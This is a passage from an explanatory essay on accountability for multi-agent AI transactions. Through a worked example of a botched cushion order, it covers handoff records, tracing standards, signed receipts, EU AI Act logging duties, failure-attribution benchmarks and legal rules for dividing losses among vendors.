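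A harder case arises when every handoff goes well. Suppose A's agent splits the job, asking B to buy 500 cushions and D to buy another 500, and tells each that the limit is $20,000. B finds expensive cushions and spends $15,000. So does D. Each has kept to the limit it was given, but together they have spent $30,000 of the retailer's money. Only A knew that there were two orders, so the company that splits a task also needs a duty to keep the total within the limit.

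## What must be recorded each time work changes hands?

A duty to pass on conditions means little unless someone can check afterwards whether a company did so. Suppose B denies that A ever told it the cushion order had to be cancellable. If neither company kept the message, the retailer cannot tell which account is true. A handoff record, an entry describing one handoff, could settle the dispute if it held the right details and both sides could trust it.

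### What an investigator needs to know

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. For the cushion order, an investigator would also need to know on whose behalf the agents were working and what each was allowed to do. Because permission can change during a task, *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires a record that shows whether each agent had authority when it acted. That would matter if the retailer withdrew A's permission at noon and B's agent was still working at 12:05.

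Times help to establish causes as well. C's number can explain B's faulty draft only if B's agent received it before writing the draft.

The record should also identify the versions that ran, because a vendor can change the model behind an agent overnight. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a signature of its current code and model. C's tool uses no AI model, so its record should identify the version of the data.

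Rerunning a task is a poor substitute for keeping the messages, because the same model can answer the same request differently the next day. For that reason, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes recording the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and extends this proposal to AI agents.

### The records for the cushion order

The two handoffs would produce records like these, with invented times and version numbers:

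| Field | A's agent to B's agent | B's agent to C's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| On whose behalf | The retailer | A customer of A's, under a code |
| Authority | Find a supplier and draft an order, but don't pay | Read the data on one product |
| Conditions | 1,000 cushions, at most $20,000, cancellable | None |
| Sent | The full request, including all three conditions | A product code |
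| Returned | A draft for 1,000 packs at $100,000, final sale | Pack size: 1 |
| Versions | A's agent 4.2, B's agent 2.9 and the model behind each | B's agent 2.9 and its model, C's data from that morning |
| Sent and returned at | 10:00:00 and 10:00:40 | 10:00:12 and 10:00:13 |

The first record shows that the condition was dropped, because the request included the word "cancellable" and the draft that came back was for a final sale. The "sent" field has to contain the message itself, because A's summary could include a condition that A mistakenly left out of the message.

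The "returned" field of the second record shows where the wrong pack size entered the chain. But a pack size of one doesn't look wrong in itself, so an investigator would have to compare it with the supplier's catalogue to find the error.

Neither record covers A's failure to check the total, because that happened after both handoffs. A's own log would have to show the payment and any checks before it. If the log shows no check, A's software may have skipped it or run it without recording it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this ambiguity as an unsolved measurement problem and suggests that software might mark the start and end of each phase of its work.

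They also prove that if a rule depends on information that no entry contains, nobody can tell from the record whether a company followed the rule. For example, a log of a million calls could not show whether B kept the right to cancel if the log left out both the conditions and the text of the messages.

### One number for the whole task

An investigator can compare the two records only if she knows they belong to the same task. W3C Trace Context, a web standard from 2020, provides a number for this purpose. A's software generates a 32-character trace identifier and attaches it to its request, along with a shorter number for that call. B's software keeps the trace identifier, records A's call as the "parent" of its own work, and puts a new call number on its request to C. The investigator can later collect every entry with the same trace identifier and use the parent numbers to put them in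 order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists both numbers among the fields of an A2A audit record, along with the caller, the recipient, the permissions and the outcome.

However, B can break the link by starting a new trace when a request arrives from outside. The standard allows this, and a company might do it for security. The two traces can then be matched only if B recorded both identifiers. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. If A, B and C each independently kept a random 1%, the chance that all three kept this order would be one in a million.

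OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in such traces. Its conventions for agents distinguish calling an agent from running a tool and provide standard labels for the agent, tool and model. By default they leave out the text of messages and the inputs and results of tool calls, which can be sensitive. An investigator with only the default trace would know that B's agent called C's tool at 10:00:12 and waited one second, but not that the tool's answer was one. Companies that want evidence for a dispute have to turn on more recording than they need to find slow software.

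### Tokens that name the user and the agent

A trace identifier shows that B worked on the retailer's task, but not that the retailer allowed it. An access token can help to show that. If A simply lent B the retailer's own token, everything B did would look like the retailer's doing. OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2020, can name the user and the acting agent separately:

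1. The retailer authorises A's agent. An authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, gives the agent a token that names the retailer as the user and A's agent as the actor, with permission to draft orders and pay for them.
2. A's agent presents that token and requests one for B's agent, with permission only to draft.
3. The new token still names the retailer as the user. It names B's agent as the current actor and can list A's agent as an earlier one.
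4. B's agent can exchange its token in the same way for one that only allows reading C's data.

Permissions should narrow at every step, so that B cannot pass on a power to pay that it never had. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call this the governing principle, but note that companies have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If A's token allows "draft orders" and B's allows "basic purchasing", C's software can't determine whether the permission has narrowed. The token exchange standard leaves that judgement to the authorisation server. It also bars recipients from using the list of earlier actors to decide whether to grant access.

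Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised which action at the third or fourth handoff. An IETF draft for AI agents combined existing standards to tie each agent to its owner, but its security section still read "TODO Security".

Tokens would have documented B's authority, but they would not have saved the cushion order. B had permission to draft an order and did so. The right to cancel was a term of that order, so a token that controlled only B's permissions would not have protected that right.

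### Receipts that both sides hold

The obvious weakness of A's log as evidence against B is that A wrote it. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) describes a service provider that must decide whether to accept another company's account when that company also controls the log supporting it. US courts generally admit routine business records, but an opponent can argue that a record's source is untrustworthy.

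Part of the solution is to make changes visible. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and any change to the record produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so an edit to an old entry breaks every later link. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale from zero to three:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
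| 1 | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no code protects each one |
| 2 | A hash chain links the entries |
| 3 | Digital signatures let outsiders verify the entries |

Even at level three, A can sign a false entry, and signing an old log today doesn't show whether it was changed yesterday. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a signature proves only that the company committed itself to its account, not that the action happened.

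Exchanging receipts gives each company something that the other has signed:

1. A's software signs the request, with its conditions, and sends it.
2. Before B's agent starts work, B's software returns a signed receipt with the time and the hash of the request.
3. B's software signs the finished draft, together with the hash of the request it answers, and sends both.
4. A's software signs a receipt for the draft.

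B can no longer deny receiving the word "cancellable", and A can't add the word afterwards, because the new hash would not match B's receipt. A and B could still falsify the record together, so the retailer should ask for a copy of the hashes. The receipt proves only that the message reached B's software, not that B's AI model took the condition into account. If B refuses to sign, A can program its agent to send the work to another company.

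A receipt's value as evidence depends on which company holds the signing key. A receipt that A signed for its own agent's request would add little to A's log. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiver of an agent's request sign the receipt. It contrasts this with two existing designs, Agent Receipts and a product from Attested Intelligence, in which the side that operates the agent holds the key.

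Receipts also have to outlast the systems that produced them, and many MCP servers disappear within days. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) therefore bundles the message, signatures and proof of authority so that a reviewer can check them later without contacting either company's servers. In this scheme, a log entry supports only the claim that a company logged the message. Showing that the other company received it requires that company's signed receipt.

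### What disappears if B keeps no log

Nian and colleagues offer two measures of how well a record identifies those responsible. For each relevant step, they list everyone in the chain of responsibility, from whatever acted back to the person or company that started the task. They then measure how much of that list an auditor can recover without a gap.

- Attribution completeness is the share of steps for which the auditor can recover the whole chain.
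- Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover per step.

The cushion order has five relevant steps. Suppose B keeps no log and starts a new trace when it calls C. C's records would then identify B as the customer but contain nothing about A.

| Step | Full chain | Links in full | Links recoverable without B's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's agent sends the request | A, retailer | 2 | 2 |
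| B's agent calls C's tool | B, A, retailer | 3 | 1 |
| C's tool returns the pack size | C, B, A, retailer | 4 | 2 |
| B's agent returns the draft | B, A, retailer | 3 | 3 |
| A's agent pays | A, retailer | 2 | 2 |

With complete records, attribution completeness is 5/5, or 100%, and chain depth is 14/5, or 2.8. Without B's log, the auditor can recover the whole chain for only three of the five steps, so completeness falls to 60% and depth to 10/5, or 2.0. If the retailer can get only A's log, it learns nothing about the two steps that involve C. Completeness is still 60%, but depth falls to 7/5, or 1.4.

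Forwarding the trace identifier would fix most of this. If B's software passed on A's identifier, an auditor could match C's entries with A's, and both measures would return to their full values even though B kept no records.

But the measures count links in the chain, and a dispute often depends on what the companies sent each other. Only A's log contains the request with the condition and the draft without it. Only C's log contains the pack size, so if C changed it from one to ten after the loss, B would have no record to contradict the change. Nian and colleagues measure that kind of gap separately, by the share of necessary details that are preserved for each recorded action.

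They also tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text when logs are missing. Each agent's model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its words. Among teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, they report agent-level attribution of only about 22% to 24%, compared with roughly 4% at best for the other methods they tested. The technique could help show that B's agent wrote a paragraph of the draft, but it couldn't trace the pack size, because C's tool has no language model and a single digit is too short to carry a pattern.

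### Three logs that don't fit together

Even if A, B and C all keep careful logs, an investigator may struggle to combine them. A might file the job under a purchase order number and B under a task number. One might use local time and the other Greenwich time. A might keep entries for a year and B for 30 days. Otsuka and colleagues found that no standard ensures that the logs of three companies in a delegation chain are consistent, refer to one another or even use compatible formats. Trace Context supplies a shared number, but it doesn't specify what the entries must contain or require anyone to keep them.

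Surveys suggest that many organisations can't track their own agents either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Otsuka and colleagues cite a Gravitee survey in which 24.4% reported full visibility of communication between agents. Strata and Gravitee both sell software for managing agents, so they benefit from alarming results, but the two figures are close.

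The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on part of the problem. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Earlier that month, NIST (2026) published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, which included questions about auditing and how to stop anyone from later denying an agent's actions. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session on 10 November. That announcement still described the project to demonstrate agent identification and authorisation as "planned".

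NIST has published two blog posts on the subject, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, August 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026). NIST says each agent needs its own identifier, tied to the identity of the user or system operating it. That would help record who called whom in a handoff, but it would not make B write down the conditions.

An IETF draft defines a portable signed receipt for access decisions, but *Notarized Agents* reported in June that the IETF group working on transparent records for supply chains had no draft covering AI agents' tool calls. Researchers proposed more designs through the autumn, but none is yet a common standard that would make the three vendors' logs compatible.

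### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system's performance. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period, and financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

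Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, these start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and they won't cover the cushion order.

The EU AI Act's logging articles don't always cover every company in a delegation chain. Suppose a caterer screens job applicants with company A's hiring agent, which asks company B's agent to check qualifications. A and the caterer must keep the logs they control. B controls its own logs, but if its agent isn't a high-risk system, these articles don't require B to keep them. A would have to get B to commit to keeping them in the written agreement that the Act requires between the two companies.

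Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could expire long before then. The Act also doesn't specify the fields of a handoff record, so a company might comply and still be unable to explain a bad result. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that organisations that followed the rules have repeatedly been unable to reconstruct a decision after an automated system failed.

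### Trade secrets and personal data

B may object that full records would reveal its suppliers, its methods and perhaps its prices. Most disputes wouldn't require B to reveal its methods, because the records in the table contain only what passed between companies, and A already has everything that B sent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, but B could keep those logs private unless a court ordered otherwise. The record of B's call to C is more awkward, because it would show A where B buys its data, and A could then go to C directly.

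One compromise is to log a hash of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. Under *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the company that receives a request keeps a signed log of the requesting agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and this hash. B could let A see such a log without revealing what B had asked.

In the cushion case, though, that log would have missed the error. The input to C's tool was a correct product code, and the mistake was in the reply, which the log doesn't record. Pack sizes are small whole numbers, so if the log included a hash of the reply, anyone could find the answer by hashing the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and seeing which one matched. To prevent this, C would have to combine the answer with a long random number before hashing it and reveal that number only in a dispute. Somebody must also keep the original answer, because the hash can only be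 used to check an answer that someone still has.

B and C could encrypt their original records and deposit them with a custodian that has no stake in the outcome, which would open them only if both agreed or a court ordered it. The custodian would need to be paid, and a store of many companies' secrets would attract thieves. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead anchors its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger, so that a third party can verify them without trusting either company. That protects the records from alteration but doesn't settle who should be allowed to read them.

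Personal data makes the conflict sharper. In the lunch order, a useful record would include the guest's peanut allergy, which is health data under the GDPR. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and delete it when they no longer need it, although they may keep data to defend legal claims. The companies could reduce the risk by recording that a safety condition existed and passed from agent to agent, while only the caterer kept the guest's name. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that any technique removes the conflict entirely, because an investigator has to link events across agents and over time, while privacy depends on keeping them unlinked. They found no framework that achieves both. Nian and colleagues recommend redaction, encryption and selective recording, but concede that they haven't established which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

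### Cost, and the incentive to record little

Keeping these records takes little computing time. In tests that Nian and colleagues report, a program that intercepted each tool call, checked it against a set of rules and wrote a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The AI model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The program wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Some of the same researchers built the program. It recorded the immediate actor but only part of the chain behind it, so the 8.3 milliseconds doesn't include the time needed to join records across companies. A million handoff records of five kilobytes each would fill five gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar a month in ordinary cloud storage. Most of the expense would be in staff, security and lawyers' time when somebody demands the records.

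The stronger reason to keep poor records is that good ones can make a company lose a lawsuit. B's log would prove that its agent dropped the condition, and B may prefer disputing A's account to certain defeat. Courts can counter this with an adverse inference, the assumption that evidence a party fails to produce would have hurt its case. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality.

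Modern rules make it harder for a court to presume that lost records were unfavourable. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume this about electronic records only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them, and should have preserved them because it was in a lawsuit or expected one. B therefore takes a serious risk if it deletes its log after the retailer complains, but the rule generally doesn't apply if B never kept a log. The EU's directive on defective products is stricter with a defendant that fails to disclose relevant evidence, but it doesn't help the retailer.

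A contract can close that gap. A and B could agree that if only one of them can produce a signed record of a handoff, a court or arbitrator should treat that record as correct unless the other disproves it. B would then have a reason to keep its own copy, because without one it would have no record to set against A's. The term is fair only if each side's record must include the other's receipt. Otherwise, A could write whatever it liked and benefit from it.

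*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of making the records fit together to whoever operates the orchestration layer, which in the cushion example is A. A starts the trace and chooses B, so it can insist on receipts before any work begins. It can get receipts from C only by making B promise to require them. A shouldn't be the only company holding the records, because it paid the $100,000 without checking the limit.

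## Can the records show which company's agent caused the harm?

Even if A, B and C all kept complete, honest logs of the cushion order and handed them over, someone would still have to work out what went wrong. That is quick for a chain of two handoffs, but some agents' logs run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers are testing whether software can do it. They call the problem failure attribution, which means identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the trace of a failed task. Most define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed.

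### The first benchmark

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 set of logs from 184 failed tasks. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that software assembled the team of agents in 126 cases, with logs averaging about nine steps, and people designed the team in the other 58, with logs averaging 52 steps. Experts marked one agent and one decisive step in each log. Language models then analyzed the same logs, either whole, one step at a time, or by repeatedly narrowing the search to half of the remaining log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best of these methods found the marked step only about 14% of the time.

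Newer models do better with the same simple approach. When Luo and colleagues gave whole logs to Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found the marked step 28% of the time and the marked agent 66% of the time.

### What is lost when the inputs are missing

The Who&When logs contain each agent's output but not the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. The paper introduces a new benchmark, TraceElephant, built from 220 failures of three agent systems. Its traces include every agent's inputs, the tools' replies and a description of the system's setup.

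An AI agent that searched these traces for evidence named the right agent about two-thirds of the time. It was much less accurate about steps, and its accuracy fell further when the researchers removed information:

| What the trace contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs and no description of the system | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improved accuracy by 76%, a relative gain from 17% to 30%. In these tests, the software also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it used full traces to identify the correct agent 59% of the time and the correct step 26% of the time.

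A's log of the cushion order has the same gap. It shows B's draft for 1,000 packs but not the pack size that B's agent had received from C. An investigator who had only this log would probably conclude that B's agent had made an arithmetic error.

### Cases with more than one defensible answer

All these scores rest on the assumption that each failure has one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by having three experts independently mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Some of the disagreement came from different views of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another may accept their starting with code.

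When the researchers put the same question to language models several times, the answers also varied, and they often matched different experts' views. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated the models' ability by marking reasonable answers wrong. That is good news for a developer who wants a list of things to fix, but less helpful to a company that wants to prove another company responsible, because the same evidence shows that qualified people can read one log and name different culprits.

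*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a more cautious method that returns a set of suspect steps instead of a single one. The method uses past failures with known labels to determine how large the set must be to include the labelled step at a chosen rate. At a rate of 90%, one set in ten would still miss it. In the cushion case, the method could correctly return a set containing steps by A, B and C, but the companies still wouldn't know whose agent caused the harm.

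### The best results of autumn 2026

Two kinds of method did well in the autumn. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on labelled failures to recognise the wording that distinguishes a decisive error from later entries that repeat it. CoLFA instead reduces how much a language model has to read. It works backwards from the final result, following the handoffs and the distinctive numbers and phrases that recur in different agents' entries. It then gives the model those steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), published earlier, in August, presents a trained method that combines evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that took it.

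| Method | Benchmark | Source of the failures | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro | One error inserted by researchers | 91% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant | Agents' own mistakes | 27% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | Automatically labelled, some with inserted errors | 63% |
| ASCon | TraceElephant | Agents' own mistakes | 19% |
| CoLFA | Who&When | Agents' own mistakes | 45–47% |
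| CoLFA | LongRCA | Agents' own mistakes, in logs averaging 156 steps | 22–24% |

The high scores come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* generated 12,326 of them by replaying the successful start of a task exactly and then inserting one error. Each failure therefore has a known cause, but real failures rarely have exactly one error in an otherwise sound log. The log of the cushion order, for example, has three errors.

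CoLFA's results also somewhat support keeping handoff records. When Luo and colleagues gave two models every step in detail instead of using the handoffs to select steps, accuracy on Who&When fell from 47% to 42% with one model and from 45% to 39% with the other.

Some scores reflect the benchmark more than the method. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. In most of those failures, a customer-service agent gave up, and the labels by convention marked the point where it did. On TraceElephant, Duan and colleagues found that the same rule was right only 2% of the time. Still, anyone who relies on an attribution tool should know how the tool compares with this rule, which would always pick A in the cushion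 case because A made the payment.

### Replaying the task with one step corrected

Experts who label a log are guessing what would have happened if a step had gone differently. In a counterfactual test, the investigator restores everything to the moment before a step, corrects that step, reruns the task from there and checks whether the failure disappears.

Because an AI model can act differently each time, one successful rerun with a corrected action proves little. The agent might have recovered without the correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore includes a control. It restores the task to the same moment and lets the agent continue, five times with the corrected action and five times with the original one, then subtracts one success rate from the other.

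Suppose the cushion order comes out right in all five reruns after someone corrects C's answer to ten. With the wrong answer left in place, the order comes out right in one rerun out of five, because in that run B's agent happens to look at the supplier's catalogue. The correction then raises the success rate from 20% to 100%, an effect of 80 percentage points.

Canale and Soulis used this score to test 13 AI models on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The best score was 51 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. For five of the failures, no model's correction worked. In one failed run, the models disagreed about where to intervene, and two different steps passed the test. Rewriting an email at step 43 raised the success rate from one in five to five in five, and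 looking up a particular order at step 34 raised it from zero to three in five.

Replays have also cast doubt on labels based on reading alone. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted failed coding tasks from many points along the way, an average of 331 times per failure, to measure how the chance of success changed. They asked four AI models to read the same 47 failures and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. The chance did not fall at all at about two-thirds of the steps the models marked. Two of the models also found a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of those ten, but the chance of success also didn't fall at half of the annotator's marked steps that were tested.

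The figures come from single agents writing code, so they may not apply to agents that trade with one another. They do show that even a capable model or a person with relevant experience can read a log and give a plausible but wrong account of the cause.

### Replaying an agent that belongs to someone else

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should claim an agent failed because of something in its history without rerunning the agent with that part of the history changed. Someone reading a finished log can't tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They also want researchers to measure how faithfully a replay reproduces the original run, and they found no such measurement reported for any of the methods they reviewed.

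Their own experiment shows how a replay can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 moments in a simulated task whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one five times. A program following fixed rules made the choices, with no AI model involved. The five copies of each moment always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed all the differences. The final outcome was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

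Even in a sealed environment with no network, Shen and colleagues could exactly reproduce only 70 of 94 runs. Runs are harder to reproduce when the model is on a vendor's servers. Shah notes that these models can give different answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to remove randomness, because the servers process requests in batches and batch size can change how numbers are rounded. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists further obstacles, including hidden state, irreversible actions and outside services that change.

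The cushion order has all of these. Only B can restore its agent's instructions, memory and model to what they were at 10:00:13. C may have corrected its data since. Repeating the order with the real supplier would cost another $100,000, so an investigator would need a simulated one. A has to trust the result if B runs the test on its own machines, and can test only its own part if B refuses.

But some of the work needs no AI model. A rule blocking payments over $20,000 would clearly have blocked this one. C's tool only looks up a number, so the investigator can replace "one" with "ten" and ask B to rerun its agent from there. Repeated runs are most needed for the lost right to cancel. If B's agent drops such a condition in 5% of orders, five reruns will miss the error 77% of the time. It would take 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

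The original messages already prove that B's agent dropped the condition on this occasion, so reruns in which it kept the condition would not clear B. Reruns can help estimate how often the agent drops it, which bears on whether B should have known.

### Three faults, and a benchmark that wants one

The counterfactual test identifies all three vendors as causes of the cushion loss, as does the simpler test of removing one act at a time. Shah shows that this is a general problem. When two faults cause a failure only in combination, correcting either one prevents it, so each appears fully responsible and their effects add up to about 200%. Shah divides the effect among the steps with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

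Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by adopting a rule that leaves one answer. Four such rules, applied to the same cushion log, point to three different companies:

| Rule for choosing one culprit | Result |
|---|---|
| The earliest step whose correction prevents the failure | C, for the pack size |
| The earliest decisive error, with a tool's reply counted as part of the step that called the tool | B, because C has no step of its own |
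| The missed check, if a later agent was responsible for catching the error | A, for not comparing the total with the limit |
| The latest step at which letting the agent decide again could still save the task | A, if its software sometimes checks |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the first rule as its convention and acknowledges that several steps can qualify. Luo and colleagues use the second way of counting tools, Chen and colleagues use the third rule, and Shah uses the fourth. Each is reasonable for debugging one developer's system, since that developer will fix whatever faults turn up. When the steps belong to different companies, the choice of rule can decide which company is blamed.

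The condition on the fourth rule can change which company is blamed. Suppose A's software checks the total on 90% of orders but skipped this one. Letting A's agent decide again would then save the task nine times out of ten, so the rule assigns the blame to A. If A had never built a check, letting its agent decide again would change nothing, and the latest step that could still save the task would be B's draft. A would shift the blame to B by taking no precautions. The measurements of Shen and colleagues have the same property, because they compare each step with what that same agent would usually do. That comparison makes sense for deciding when to restart an agent, but a court would want to know what a careful company's agent would have done, and an investigator can test that only by inserting the missing check.

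### Causing a loss without breaching a duty

Suppose C had promised to update its data every morning and had done so. The supplier switched from single cushions to packs of ten at noon, and B's agent made its call at one o'clock. C's answer would still be the earliest step that, if corrected, would have prevented the loss, but C might owe nothing because it had kept its promise.

A's breach, by contrast, was a failure to run a check, so the log has no entry for it. Software that picks one entry from the log can at best pick something nearby, such as the payment. Failures of this kind may be common. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures by customer-service agents, only 66, or 11%, had a step after which success was no longer possible. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing.

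Chen and colleagues can attribute a missed check to the agent that should have made it, but only if someone has already specified that the check was that agent's job. In the cushion case, A and B would dispute whose job it was. Their contract and the law of negligence determine the answer, which the investigator needs before running the software.

The careless act may also have happened long before the task. If B's engineers decided last spring to release an agent that could drop a buyer's conditions, the evidence is in design documents, test results and customers' complaints, not in the trace of one order.

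Replays can still help with one part of the legal question, the probability of harm, which a court needs to apply the Learned Hand formula to B. Repeated runs can be used to estimate how often B's agent drops a condition, and runs with a check in place to estimate how many of those errors the check would catch. As an example of such evidence, Canale and Soulis had five AI models review every irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect. On runs that were heading for failure, the reviewers raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points. The reviewers also intervened in one to eight of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, with little effect on the outcome. In the lunch case, where no simple formula can compare peanut noodles with an allergy note, the guest could use results like these to argue that a workable check existed.

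### What a court would need

In US federal courts, a party that offers expert evidence must show that the evidence more likely than not comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. Since *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it, along with its known or potential error rate and the standards that control its use.

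The error rate has to come from failures like the one in dispute. RecordRoute's 91% accuracy would mislead a jury about an ordinary commercial failure, for which 27% is closer. Accuracy also depends on whether the method was trained on similar agents. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks left out of its training, its accuracy fell to 49%, the same as always naming the last step. The 66% accuracy for naming agents on TraceElephant is an average over many failures. It does not mean that a particular finding against B has a 66% chance of being right, so it does not by itself meet a standard of "more likely than not". A court should also ask how often the tool names a culprit when nothing went wrong.

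Both sides should agree on the question, the tool and the number of runs before anyone sees a result, and the court should see every run. When Canale and Soulis had one model diagnose the same failures twice, it picked the same step as the cause only 74% of the time. If a tool identified B as the cause on 30% of attempts, A could run it five times and have an 83% chance of getting at least one report against B.

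The experts' access to evidence matters as much as the accuracy of their tools. If B's expert can read B's inputs and restart B's agent while A's expert has only A's log, A's expert is less likely to find the step that caused the harm. On TraceElephant, removing the inputs cut the share of cases in which the right step was named from 30% to 19%. A's expert would need the same records and versions as B's, and a chance to run tests on B's agent. If B were worried about its trade secrets, a neutral expert could run the tests under a confidentiality order. This work could easily cost more than a small claim is worth, but perhaps not more than a loss of $90,000.

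Until attribution software makes fewer errors, it is better suited to showing an expert where to look. In RecordRoute's test on another set of naturally occurring failures, its first choice was right 37% of the time, but the right step was among its top three 78% of the time. An expert who checked those three steps against the messages, the contracts and the supplier's catalogue could explain the conclusion to a judge and answer questions about it.

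## Which rule for dividing the loss works best?

Experts could spend weeks investigating who caused the $90,000 loss and still disagree. A good rule for dividing the loss should therefore depend on that investigation as little as possible. It should also get the victim paid, give companies a reason to prevent future losses, spare small vendors ruinous bills and work even when one company is bankrupt.

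We compare five rules, ignoring liability caps and assuming that everyone can pay. We also assume that a court with complete records would put 50% of the fault on A, 40% on B and 10% on C, and that the companies had agreed on one safeguard, which was to compare the total with the spending limit and log the comparison.

| Rule | Retailer bears | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer pays | $90,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
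| The orchestrating agent's vendor pays unless it proves another's fault (here A proves nothing) | $0 | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| All vendors are jointly liable, with recourse by fault | $0 | $45,000 | $36,000 | $9,000 |
| Each vendor pays by fault | $0 | $45,000 | $36,000 | $9,000 |
| Whoever lacked the agreed safeguard pays | $0 | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |

### The deployer pays

This rule needs no logs, and everyone knows in advance who bears the loss. The deployer chose to use an agent, benefits from it and can limit what the agent spends. In the lunch case, the guest would claim against the caterer. In the cushion case, the deployer is also the victim, so the retailer would recover nothing.

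That outcome is hard to defend, because the retailer gave correct instructions and the three companies that could have prevented the loss would pay nothing. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which people who have no meaningful control over a chain of agents are included only to absorb liability. The retailer would be in much the same position.

Defenders of the rule can argue that a large deployer might demand better contracts or move to safer vendors, but a small shop can't see how B or C works and has little power to bargain. The rule is better at giving an outsider someone to claim from than at deciding who should finally bear the cost.

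### A presumption against the orchestrating agent's vendor

Srinivasan suggests this presumption to legislators as one option, alongside joint liability and division by fault. It is appealing because A chose B, had the retailer's conditions, received the draft and made the payment. The retailer would have to show only that A's agent took on the task and that a loss followed. A would then have to investigate, and it can demand records from its partners before any work begins.

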